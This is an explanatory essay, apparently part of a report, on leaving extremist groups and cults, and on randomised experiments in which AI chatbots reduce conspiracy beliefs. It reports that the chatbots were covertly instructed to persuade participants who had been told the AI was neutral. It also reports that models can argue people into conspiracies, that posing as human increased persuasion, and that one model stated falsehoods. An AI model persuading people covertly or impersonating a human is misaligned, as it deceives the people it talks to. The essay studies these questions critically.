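At Exit Sweden, former right-wing extremists do much of the work. The anthropologist Tina Wilchen Christensen, who spent several months there, describes mentors and clients doing sport and other activities together, sometimes for months, before they trust each other. The mentor then talks about ordinary life as well as leaving. A story about arguing with a girlfriend over the cleaning, for example, may show a client why people compromise. Mentors add information bit by bit, ask questions, and avoid telling clients what is right or wrong. Christensen thinks this makes it harder for clients to reject a new idea and go back to the old one.

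Clients also have to practise living differently. Kate had left an extreme-right group ten years before Christensen interviewed her, but she still flew into a rage over small things and then had to apologise. She could not always tell how to react without aggression. Exit Sweden encourages its clients to take up activities with new people, partly so that they can learn such skills by using them.

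Former members have advantages as mentors. A neo-Nazi who dismisses a social worker as an enemy may listen to a former neo-Nazi, and the mentor's life shows that leaving is possible. But *When good intentions are not enough*, a study of Exit Sweden's mentoring, argues that mentors need more than a shared past. *How extremist experiences become valuable knowledge in EXIT programmes* describes how former neo-Nazis had to change their own identity and self-understanding before they could support anyone else.

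The CREST review found eight good studies that discussed former members, but none clearly measured whether using them improves results. It also found that mentoring helps former members stay out themselves. However, a mentor who relies on the work to stay out may find it hard to let a client go.

### Why the reviews disagree

Lewis and colleagues wrote two reviews for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. For the first, they searched for studies in seven languages testing whether case management reduces radicalisation, and found no randomised experiments or close approximations to one. All 47 studies that met their other criteria were about how staff ran the programmes.

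The second review, *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025), covers work with people aged 19 or under outside courts, prisons and probation. Only one of its 29 studies tested effectiveness. In that study, young people at risk in an East African city attended a group programme, and some also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 82% lower for those who had the extra support, but the data are reasonably compatible with a reduction anywhere from 10% to 96% (the 95% confidence interval). The reviewers judged the study to be at serious risk of bias and drew no conclusion from it.

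CREST is more positive. After a close analysis of 29 of its 95 coded reports, it concludes that programmes "generally work", since most participants in most programmes report or show some improvement. The two verdicts can be reconciled because CREST mainly describes what happened to participants, while Lewis and colleagues ask what would have happened to them without the programme. A man who leaves prison, turns 30, has a child and sees a mentor every week may well be less extreme two years later, but it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to the mentor. CREST also does not establish which programmes work best. The Campbell verdict is the safer one for anyone deciding whether to fund a programme, though Lewis and colleagues point out that it does not mean the programmes fail.

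The evidence about which components help most is weaker. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* screened 11,836 studies of work with people who were already radicalised and kept 17. In these, education, job training and social activities succeeded more often than religious education or online challenges to extremist ideas. Programmes that tried to change beliefs were harder to run and, on average, less effective than those aimed at disengagement and a return to ordinary life.

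This is only a weak reason to doubt that argument alone will free many people. The studies had serious weaknesses, and programmes with practical aims may have had an easier task, since getting someone onto a training course is easier than changing their politics. Researchers have tested argument by itself more rigorously. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, another Campbell review, found 12 randomised trials of messages designed to counter extremist stories. But the studies it covers mainly used school and university students, few of whom are likely to have belonged to a violent group.

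The reviewers know more about what makes a programme run well. In the case-management review, delivery went better when staff were skilled and well matched to the client, adapted their help to that person, and could build trust. Strong relationships also helped in the work with young people. CREST also treats trust as central, because clients who distrust the people running a programme are unlikely to accept what it offers. All this evidence concerns delivery, however, and a client who trusts a mentor and turns up every week may still go back to the group.

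Several obstacles involve the state. Seventeen studies in the case-management review found that too much attention to risk hindered the work, and eight described how counter-terrorism law could undermine rehabilitation. A client who thinks a mentor is mainly there to watch for danger has good reason to keep quiet. Practitioners tend to prefer voluntary programmes but struggle to reach people who will not volunteer, and Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether voluntary or compulsory programmes work better.

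They also found that staff were sometimes reluctant to close cases and that ending the relationship smoothly could be difficult. The help depends on trust, which can make it harder for both sides to stop.

### Counter Conversations

Most programmes wait for a referral or a phone call. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, tried approaching people directly. With money from Facebook, it arranged for trained people to send private messages to strangers who were showing signs of radicalisation on the site. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) reports the results.

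The team found more than 42,000 users who had commented on public pages that attracted supporters of the extreme right or Islamist extremism. Software narrowed these to about 7,000 by searching their comments for violent and dehumanising language. Researchers then checked a sample of 1,600 by hand and selected 814. Former extremists, survivors of extremist violence and professional counsellors wrote to as many of the 814 as they had time for.

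| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 814 | |
| Sent a message | 569 | 70% |
| Replied | 112 | 20% |
| Exchanged five or more messages | 76 | 68% |
| Showed a possible sign of impact | 8 | 11% |

One stranger in five replied, which is impressive for an unsolicited message about extremism. But only eight people, 1.4% of those contacted, showed signs of impact, and the team counted rather modest things as signs, such as saying that the conversation had changed their mind or affected how they behaved online, or asking to continue by phone or in person. Of those who suggested they had changed their minds, two in five stopped posting extremist material on their own pages. That is three people at most, and they may have gone on reading it in private.

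The person who had the longest and most promising conversations began by asking people to say more about what they were sharing, then offered another view without judging them. More forceful messages also got replies, but those conversations were less likely to show signs of impact. Small talk about a shared interest rarely developed further, and all eight of the promising conversations dealt openly with extremism. Speed also mattered, as the quickest to answer kept more than 80% of their conversations going, including one that lasted over 500 exchanges. A chatbot could reply that quickly to any number of people at once.

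Former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply, but they completed the fewest conversations because they had other work to do. Counsellors completed the most conversations, and survivors had the longest ones. Davey and colleagues suggest training counsellors if the work is to grow, because there are far more counsellors than former extremists willing to do it.

The project also had an ethical problem. The people sending messages had to explain the project only if asked. Seven recipients learned its purpose, and all of them broke off contact or became hostile. Seven is a small number, and people who ask are probably suspicious already. Still, Davey and colleagues count it as an advantage of online contact that a conversation need not be labelled as an intervention. The objection to covert meetings in exit counselling applies here too.

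We also don't know whether the messages did more good than harm. Some people blocked the sender or replied aggressively, and Davey and colleagues admit that they could not tell whether the contact had hardened anyone's views. The 245 people who were selected but never messaged might have been a rough comparison group if researchers had tracked what both groups posted afterwards.

An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues more broadly that brief online contacts can create an opening but lack the long trust-building that programmes such as Exit Sweden rely on. In ISD's later *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan recommend that anyone using chatbots for prevention keep humans involved and have the work independently evaluated.

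### Why it is so hard to tell

An evaluator might first ask whether people who have been through a programme commit another terrorist offence, since this is what the public cares about most. Very few released prisoners do, with or without a programme, so it is hard to tell whether a programme makes a difference.

*The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) followed 629 people convicted of terrorism-related offences in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. By June 2020, 20 had committed another offence of any kind, nine of them while still in prison. Of the 354 who had been released, 11 had reoffended, or about 3.1%. For ordinary offenders, the rate is usually between 30% and 60% within three to five years.

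None of the 11 was convicted of a terrorist offence after release. Their offences included theft, forgery, drug offences, illegal use of food stamps and, in one case, driving without a licence. The closest to an exception was a smuggler who had once brought members of Hezbollah into the country and went back to smuggling for money.

These people had not been through a deradicalisation programme, because American federal prisons did not offer one to convicted terrorists. If a programme elsewhere reported that only 3% of its clients had reoffended, that would therefore be very weak evidence that it worked. Hodwitz concludes that harsh restrictions after release are unnecessary, but Camden (2026) warns in *Terrorism's Second Act* that a growing number of convicted terrorists will soon leave prison and that there is no plan for those who might reoffend.

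Suppose a government wants to test a programme properly. It assigns released prisoners at random either to the programme or to ordinary supervision, and it hopes that the programme will halve reoffending, from 3% to 1.5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall if it is real (the trial's "power") and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm of the trial:

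n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reoffending rates, 0.03 and 0.015. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The first term is about 7.85, the square bracket is 0.0291 + 0.0148, or about 0.0439, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000225. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives about 1,530 people in each arm, or 3,060 in all. About 46 people under ordinary supervision would reoffend, compared with 23 in the programme.

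In Hodwitz's data, about 17 people a year left prison. At that rate, recruiting enough participants for the trial would take 180 years. That trial would count reoffending of every kind, including unlicensed driving. Terrorist reoffending alone is rarer, so a trial measuring it would have to be even larger.

Recidivism rates vary. Hodwitz cites an American government estimate that 17% of released Guantanamo detainees had returned to terrorist groups or activities. At that rate, a trial with about 240 people in each arm could detect a halving of the rate. Few programmes have even that many clients, and fewer still could assign them at random.

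The same arithmetic makes individual failures hard to interpret. In November 2020 a man who had left prison the previous December killed four people in Vienna. CIDOB's *Deradicalisation in Germany* reports that a court had made deradicalisation counselling a condition of his parole. One case cannot show whether the counselling lowers the risk across everyone who receives it. Figures about attackers are also easy to misread. Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, cites a study of 133 people who carried out jihadist attacks in Europe, about 9% of whom already had a terrorism conviction. The study did not count people with such convictions who never went on to attack, so the 9% is not the share of convicted people who will.

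A trial could be much smaller if evaluators looked instead at things that change more often, such as whether clients still see old comrades, whether they have found work, or what they say they believe. But a prisoner hoping for parole has a strong incentive to say what assessors want to hear, and practitioners disagree on how to interpret changes in a client. Champion raises the same concerns about Aldous, a chatbot that former militants in Indonesia and the Philippines have used.

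Testing ways to help someone like Ruth would take fewer participants than testing a deradicalisation programme, because leaving a controlling group is much more common than committing a second terrorist offence. If half the members of such groups would normally still be there after two years, and help reduced that to a quarter, a trial would need only about 55 people in each arm, or 110 altogether. That is not many more than the 94 parents who answered Langone's questionnaire in 1982.

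## How far can a conversation with an AI weaken a conspiracy belief?

Exit counsellors and mentors talk with people for days or years, usually alongside practical help, so it is hard to tell how much the talking achieves. Researchers have run large randomised experiments on a narrower kind of conversation, in which someone who believes a conspiracy theory discusses it with a chatbot for a few minutes. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. It can be self-sealing, much as Lalich describes, because a believer may take missing evidence as a sign that the plotters have hidden it well.

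### One conversation from start to finish

Martin, another invented example, is filling in a paid online survey. Asked whether he finds any conspiracy theory credible, he writes that NASA staged the moon landings. On the next page, he explains that he was convinced because the flag seems to wave although there is no air on the moon, and because the government has lied about plenty of other things. A language model condenses his answers into one sentence, "NASA faked the moon landings", and Martin rates his belief in it at 80 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

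He then reads that he is about to talk with an advanced AI that is "neutral and non-judgmental". He cannot see the AI's instructions, which include his sentence and his rating and direct it to "very effectively persuade" him to stop believing the sentence. His written reasons are the opening message, so the AI's first reply explains that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out. Martin answers that NASA could have invented the rod afterwards. The AI replies that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. After three rounds he rates his original sentence again and gives it 66, a fall of 14 belief points (points on the 0 to 100 scale).

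This is a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which an AI uses evidence to answer a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Martin's 14-point drop would mean little by itself, because people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. Researchers therefore randomly assign some believers to chat with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. The effect of the argument is how much more belief falls after a debunking dialogue than after one of these unrelated chats.

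### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024). Their two main experiments involved 2,190 believers and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the debunking dialogues lowered belief by about 20% on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after an unrelated chat in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had the debunking dialogue ended below 50, on the "false" side of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. The study later won the top honour of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026).

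The researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Even if everyone who didn't respond had fully returned to it, the effect would be 12.7 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories, not discussed in the conversations, also fell by about three points. In the second experiment, people who had the dialogue were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. Their willingness to join a protest supporting it showed no clear change, but few had wanted to protest in the first place.

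The dialogues reduced belief even in theories about the 2020 American election and COVID-19, where political loyalty might have protected it. They had less effect on people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, whose belief fell 5.8 points more than the control group's.

A method this persuasive could do harm if the model's facts were wrong. A professional fact-checker checked 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. A harder case is a person who names a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, because the model is still instructed to argue against the belief. Only 1.2% of participants named one. Their belief did not fall detectably, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. This matters for Ruth, who suspects that her teacher is hiding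 something about the money. Her suspicion is also a belief about a secret plot, and quite possibly a correct one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a model can also argue people into conspiracy beliefs.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Facts are only one possible explanation for these results. Participants may have deferred to a machine that seemed impartial. A polite, private conversation may have made it easier to back down, or the length of the replies may have worn people out. The belief ratings were also open to doubt. Martin rates his belief just after spelling out his evidence, and if the summary sentence mentions the flag, a lower rating might mean only that he no longer counts the flag as evidence.

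In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American believers. In the first, they compared the original GPT-4 dialogue with seven altered versions. If belief falls much less in a version that lacks some feature, that feature helped reduce belief in the original.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief points |
|---|---|---|
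| Original dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Announced aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | The instructions presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Information only | The model had to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Earlier rating | Participants rated the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
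| Plainer sentence | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. Its instructions barred the model from using counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but still required it to make clear that the theory was false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as 9/11 victims and first responders. These conversations averaged less than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Of the people who started on the "true" side, 5.7% crossed to the "false" side, compared with 16.5% in the original dialogue.

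The no-facts version also helps test whether participants lowered their ratings mainly to please a chatbot that disagreed with them. If they had, ratings should have fallen nearly as much with this version, because the chatbot disagreed just as openly.

The other six results are weaker than they look in the table. Between 127 and 164 people took part in each altered version, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about six or seven points, more than half of the original effect. For the version that announced its aim, the best estimate is that the announcement reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of six points to an increase of two and a half. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each of the six versions kept at least half of the original effect. They have therefore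 shown that none of these features is essential, but any of them might still matter somewhat.

Even so, the result when participants were told the AI's aim is encouraging. Martin read that the AI was neutral, but it had hidden instructions to change his mind. Researchers can explain this to him after the experiment, but a service for people like Ruth would have no such excuse. It could probably tell her its purpose at the start and still be persuasive.

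Friendliness seems to have made little difference. When the model only had to inform, it did much less to build rapport or find common ground, yet belief fell as far as before. The researchers also had another model rate the opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies. Belief fell further when these messages relied on evidence, credible sources or expert opinion, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. This second result is only a correlation, because the model adapted its messages to each person, but participants' own explanations were similar. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic, while those whose belief had not changed complained of bias, weak evidence or a lack of depth.

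This need not conflict with the importance of trust in deradicalisation work. The participants in these experiments had already agreed to take a survey for money, and they had nothing to fear from a chatbot they would never use again. A mentor's client needs a reason to turn up and to come back the following week, and trust can provide one.

### A dialogue, a single message and a control group

The second experiment added a control group that talked about something else, which the first had lacked, and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, or 14.6 points, among people who had the full dialogue, and by 1.4 points in the control group. Among those who began above 50, 23.1% of the full-dialogue group ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. More people dropped out of the dialogue than out of the other groups, but assuming that no one who dropped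 out had changed their mind reduced the effect only slightly, to 12.5 points.

These are large effects for a few minutes' conversation, but the average score afterward, 65.9, is still well above the midpoint. The average participant went from fairly sure to less sure, and more than three quarters of the believers did not fall below the midpoint. Martin, with a score of 66, would probably still tell a friend that there was something odd about the moon landings.

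A third group in this experiment described their belief and their reasons as usual, but then read a single message the model had written in reply instead of having a conversation. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Measured against the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to just over 100%. This comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more, so the back-and-forth may add something. But most of the effect seems to come from giving people a good answer to their own reasons.

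That could matter to someone with little time or privacy. Ruth might be able to read one message in the café's stockroom when she could not safely hold a conversation.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are many centuries old, and prejudice gives people a reason to hold on to them that they may not have for a theory about the moon landings. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on 1,224 American adults who believed at least one such theory, for instance that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told it to concentrate on facts instead of scolding people. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control group that discussed working from home, which was similar to the effect for more familiar theories.

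Another group had the same chat about working from home, then read a bare warning that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this warning. Since the warning made the researchers' opinion obvious, participants' wish to give an acceptable answer cannot explain most of the change.

The study also suggests that leaflets often fail because people have such varied reasons for their beliefs. When participants explained why they believed in the "Great Replacement", the idea that a plot is under way to replace white Christians, 60% of the distinct claims came from only one person each. No leaflet could answer them all, but a model can reply to whichever one a person brings up.

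The dialogue worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed antisemitic theories most strongly. It did not improve attitudes towards Jews across the whole sample, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, ratings of Jews rose by about seven points more than in the control group.

Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the original effect on belief remained roughly a month later. Average belief in the dialogue group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 immediately after the conversation, then rose only to 70.3. The gap between the dialogue and control groups narrowed mainly because belief in the control group had drifted down in the meantime. So the people who changed their minds mostly kept their new view, but some of that change might have happened without the conversation.

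### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

*Just the Facts* also combines three experiments, with 2,594 participants in total, to test whether the method depends on trust in AI. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. For each extra point of trust, the dialogue lowered belief by about 2.1 points more. The effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, so AI can also persuade people who are wary of it.

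For *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all of them talked to GPT-4o. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about ten points, and the label made no significant difference. When people in the "expert" group commented on the conversation, 45% clearly took their partner for a human and 21% suspected an AI. The label still made no significant difference when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. However, more than 40% of participants dropped out and no group had an unrelated conversation, so the ten-point drop may overstate the effect of the argument.

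Three of the researchers who developed the original method also worked on each of these follow-up studies. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) comes from a separate team, which found a weaker effect that was larger when participants thought they were talking to a human. The participants were British and American opponents of COVID-19 vaccination who held a conspiracy theory about the disease. Belief fell by 7.1 points among those who knew they were arguing with an AI and rose by 0.8 in the control group. It fell by nearly 13 points among those who thought their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. They also considered the supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom, although the same model had written the replies.

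Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when their health is at stake, and that attitudes to AI had become more negative since the earlier study. Part of the gap may also come from their study's design, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained in that group may have been more trusting. If the gap is real, a service could persuade more people by pretending to be a person, but that would repeat the deception of the covert meeting in exit counselling.

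People can also be led to distrust an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on economic misconceptions in which people who had come to see the AI as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive and less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. A leader who already tells members that sceptical relatives hold back their progress could easily say the same about chatbots.

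### Weaker results

Several studies have found smaller effects, especially when they compared the AI with a relevant alternative, such as a fact sheet, rather than a chat about pets. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 sceptics either read a fact sheet or had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%, while the reductions from the fact sheet were below 1.9%. But their broader scepticism about vaccines did not change significantly, the effect on intentions diminished within a month, and people who mistrusted institutions changed little. Scheffler, in *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, reports a University of Pennsylvania trial in which chatbots made hesitant parents more willing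 to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but ordinary written health materials worked just as well.

These studies are not strict replications because they dealt with doubts about vaccines, which need not involve a secret plot. People also have only a few common worries about a particular vaccine, and a good leaflet can cover most of them. An AI probably has the greatest advantage where believers' reasons vary as widely as they do for the Great Replacement.

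A chatbot can also weaken beliefs without offering facts, which complicates the conclusion of *Just the Facts*. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that only asked people why they held a belief and what reservations they had. Exit Sweden's mentors prefer a similar kind of questioning. Belief fell, but no more than among people who wrote down their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. The most conspiracy-minded participants did not change. Reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Such questions may therefore make people less certain of whatever belief they are considering, true or false.

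Some people become more certain of a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI about it, which average results don't show. The inventors of the debunking dialogue opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone can try it. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61% of users became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after. Some of the site's users were surely joking, most were Democrats, and there was no control group, so the figures are weak evidence about committed believers. They do show that many users of a service open to everyone would leave at least as certain as they arrived.

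### Do believers ignore evidence?

Most of the conversations' effect on belief came from the facts the model gave rather than its sympathy. The effect appeared among people who were almost certain of their theory and among those whose friends and family shared it. Many psychologists have thought that facts are nearly useless against conspiracy theories, because the theories give people certainty, a sense of control or a feeling of being special, and believers reason their way around anything that threatens them. If that fully explained conspiracy beliefs, the facts should have worked no better than the sympathy.

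Costello and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that believers rarely meet good counterevidence. Someone who believes in a 9/11 plot may know dozens of details about melting steel and falling towers. If she argues with a relative who knows none of them and wins, she may conclude that sceptics have no answers. In line with this, the dialogue had a smaller effect on people who said the counterarguments they had heard before were weak.

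Psychological needs may still help sustain conspiracy beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, the dialogue had less effect on people when the theory was more important to their worldview. *Just the Facts* found a similar pattern, with effects of 9.8 points for more important beliefs and 14.7 for less important ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. Open-mindedness may matter too. Effects were larger among people who agreed that beliefs should change with the evidence, but they answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have affected their answers. It seems most likely that many believers respond to evidence but also have other reasons to believe, which matter more to some than to others.

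We don't yet know how far this applies to the most committed believers. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who agrees with a conspiracy theory in a survey may not be heavily invested in it or act on it. Participants in *Just the Facts* enrolled without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so it did not attract only people who wanted an argument. But they were paid survey-takers, and they risked nothing by changing their answers. According to the 2024 paper, nobody had yet tested the method on believers who are active in conspiracy groups or attend their events.

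## Does weakening a belief loosen the tie to a group?

Martin can lower his rating from 80 to 66, close the survey and carry on with his life as before. If a chatbot gave Ruth equally good evidence about her teacher and she lowered her rating, she would still have to hold on to her doubt instead of confessing it on Thursday, then talk to somebody outside the house, and then leave. The debunking experiments measured something like that initial drop in belief, in people recruited from survey panels, not from controlling groups.

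### When friends and family agree

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants before the dialogue how many of the people close to them had ever said they agreed with the theory, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The dialogue's effect was not detectably weaker among participants who reported wider agreement. In the quarter with the highest scores, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. People can apparently still respond to evidence when those close to them agree with the theory, and also when the theory is central to their view of the world.

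People may still move less when those around them share the belief. The effect across the whole experiment was about 13 points. The best estimate is that someone whose entire circle agreed would move 6.5 points less than someone whose circle did not, but the data are compatible with anything from 19 points less to six points more. The researchers calculate that the data favour "no relationship" by roughly seven to one, so their optimism is reasonable, but the experiment could have missed a substantial drop in the effect.

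Agreement among friends is also a weak stand-in for a controlling group. Participants reported whether their friends had said they agreed, not what those friends would do if the participant stopped agreeing. Martin's brother may think NASA faked the landings and not mind that Martin has changed his mind. Martin answered the survey alone, so his brother need never find out. Ruth's housemates agree with her too, but they also hear her confessions, and her bed and her job depend on staying in favour. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory cuts people off from networks that may reinforce their beliefs, and they think the result for widely shared beliefs largely answers this concern. It does for agreement, but we can't learn much from it about the risk of punishment for doubting, because nobody in the experiment faced that risk.

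### Two assassination conspiracies

People who believe conspiracy theories might be harder to persuade just after a shocking event, when emotions are strong and a chatbot has few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after two shootings. Theories about staged attacks and cover-ups spread within days of each. The first experiment, with 472 believers, began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 believers, began six days after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah in September 2025.

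Half the participants argued about their theory with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, and the rest debated cats and dogs with the model. Gemini's training data predated both events, so the researchers wrote into its instructions what investigators had confirmed, which rumours were false and what nobody yet knew. The model still wrongly told people in 34 conversations about Kirk that he had not been murdered.

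Belief in the participant's own theory fell by 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after Kirk's death. The dialogue also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and more on caution, for instance pointing out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot. This is mildly encouraging for Ruth, because a model would probably know little about one obscure meditation teacher. But the researchers suggest that these beliefs may have been easier to shift because they had not yet hardened, and Ruth's have had two years to do so.

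Participants in the Kirk experiment also answered questions about political violence, such as whether people on their own side were justified in using it to advance their goals. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support was 12.1 after the debunking dialogue, 12.0 after the chat about pets and 9.9 after the list of facts, with no detectable difference between them. Support was so low to begin with that it could hardly have fallen, so the result doesn't show whether weakening a conspiracy belief would make a violent person less violent.

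People who doubted their theory also didn't always come to trust the other side. The dialogue raised trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death by about five points but made no clear difference after the Trump shooting, when there was little official explanation to trust. Similarly, Ruth could stop trusting the teacher and still think her sister was wrong about everything else.

Later surveys gave mixed results. Two months after the Trump shooting, prosecutors charged a second man with trying to assassinate him. Among 270 believers who returned, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new attempt. After the Kirk experiment, 872 believers answered questions about a mass shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan, and the earlier dialogue had no detectable effect on their answers. Belief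 in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had been through the dialogue than in the control groups, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the survey.

### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

None of these experiments measured what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about something else.

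The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though with so few versions to compare, a modest correlation could easily go unnoticed. All eight strategies increased signing. Giving people information about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points, even though this was among the best ways to change their opinions. Helping them plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and a strategy that could draw on all the others added 23.7.

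Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mainly from people who already did. By analogy, facts might help a member who still trusts the teacher, while one who has doubted for a year may get more from help working out who to ring and where to sleep. The analogy is loose, since signing a petition takes a minute and Ruth would lose her home if she left.

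### Doubting and staying

*Hidden Heretics* (Fader, 2020) describes Yisroel, whose doubts brought him into contact with other doubters but did not lead him to leave his Hasidic community in Brooklyn. He grew up there and at 13 began to notice contradictions in the religious texts he was studying. The one teacher he told blamed masturbation for his questions, so he stopped asking. At 29, when he was working with computers, he secretly read biblical criticism and science online. He joined anonymous forums and argued with doubters, hoping to prove them wrong, but lost his own belief that God had given the Torah to Moses at Sinai.

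Yisroel stayed. He first broke a commandment in 2012, nine years after he began reading, when he switched on a musical mobile on the Sabbath to calm his crying baby. By 2014 he had a network of friends who also doubted in secret. Then a committee of rabbis and activists discovered that he had bought his daughter a science book with a section on evolution. They wanted him to sign a promise to give up social media, and threatened to expel his children from school unless he and his wife saw a religious therapist who would report back. He promised his wife that he would keep practising in front of the children.

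The committee restricted information and punished doubt, whatever one thinks of the community as a whole. Yisroel's private reading still changed his beliefs, and a chatbot could probably have done the same. But he loved his wife and children, and neither the articles nor his new friends could make it easier to leave them.

The University of Oslo's *No single path* reports that doubts about far-right groups often begin long before people leave, particularly among women. The University of Oslo's *Why do women leave the far right* describes some women in white supremacist groups who are exhausted and ashamed but still stay for a long time.

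*Experiencing religious shunning* (Grendele, Bapir-Tardy and Flax, 2023) reports that Jehovah's Witnesses are strongly advised to avoid unnecessary association with "Worldly" people. A member who begins to doubt may therefore not know any outsider well enough to call. A chatbot could be the first outsider that person talks to, but it can't give them a place to stay.

If 100 members like Ruth had a dialogue as effective as the one in *Just the Facts*, it would lead about 22 more of them to think the teacher's claim more likely false than true. If a quarter of those 22 then confided in an outsider, and a quarter of those who confided left, one or two people would leave because of the dialogue. Both quarters are guesses, because nobody has measured either. But on these assumptions, doubling the share who leave after confiding in an outsider, perhaps by finding them somewhere to live, would help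 as much as making the AI twice as persuasive.

### Belief first or belonging first?

That calculation assumes that people belong to a group because they believe what it teaches. On a rival account, they join for company, pick up the group's beliefs and keep them while they belong. Some scholars similarly regard conspiracy theories as signals of loyalty more than attempts to find out what is true.

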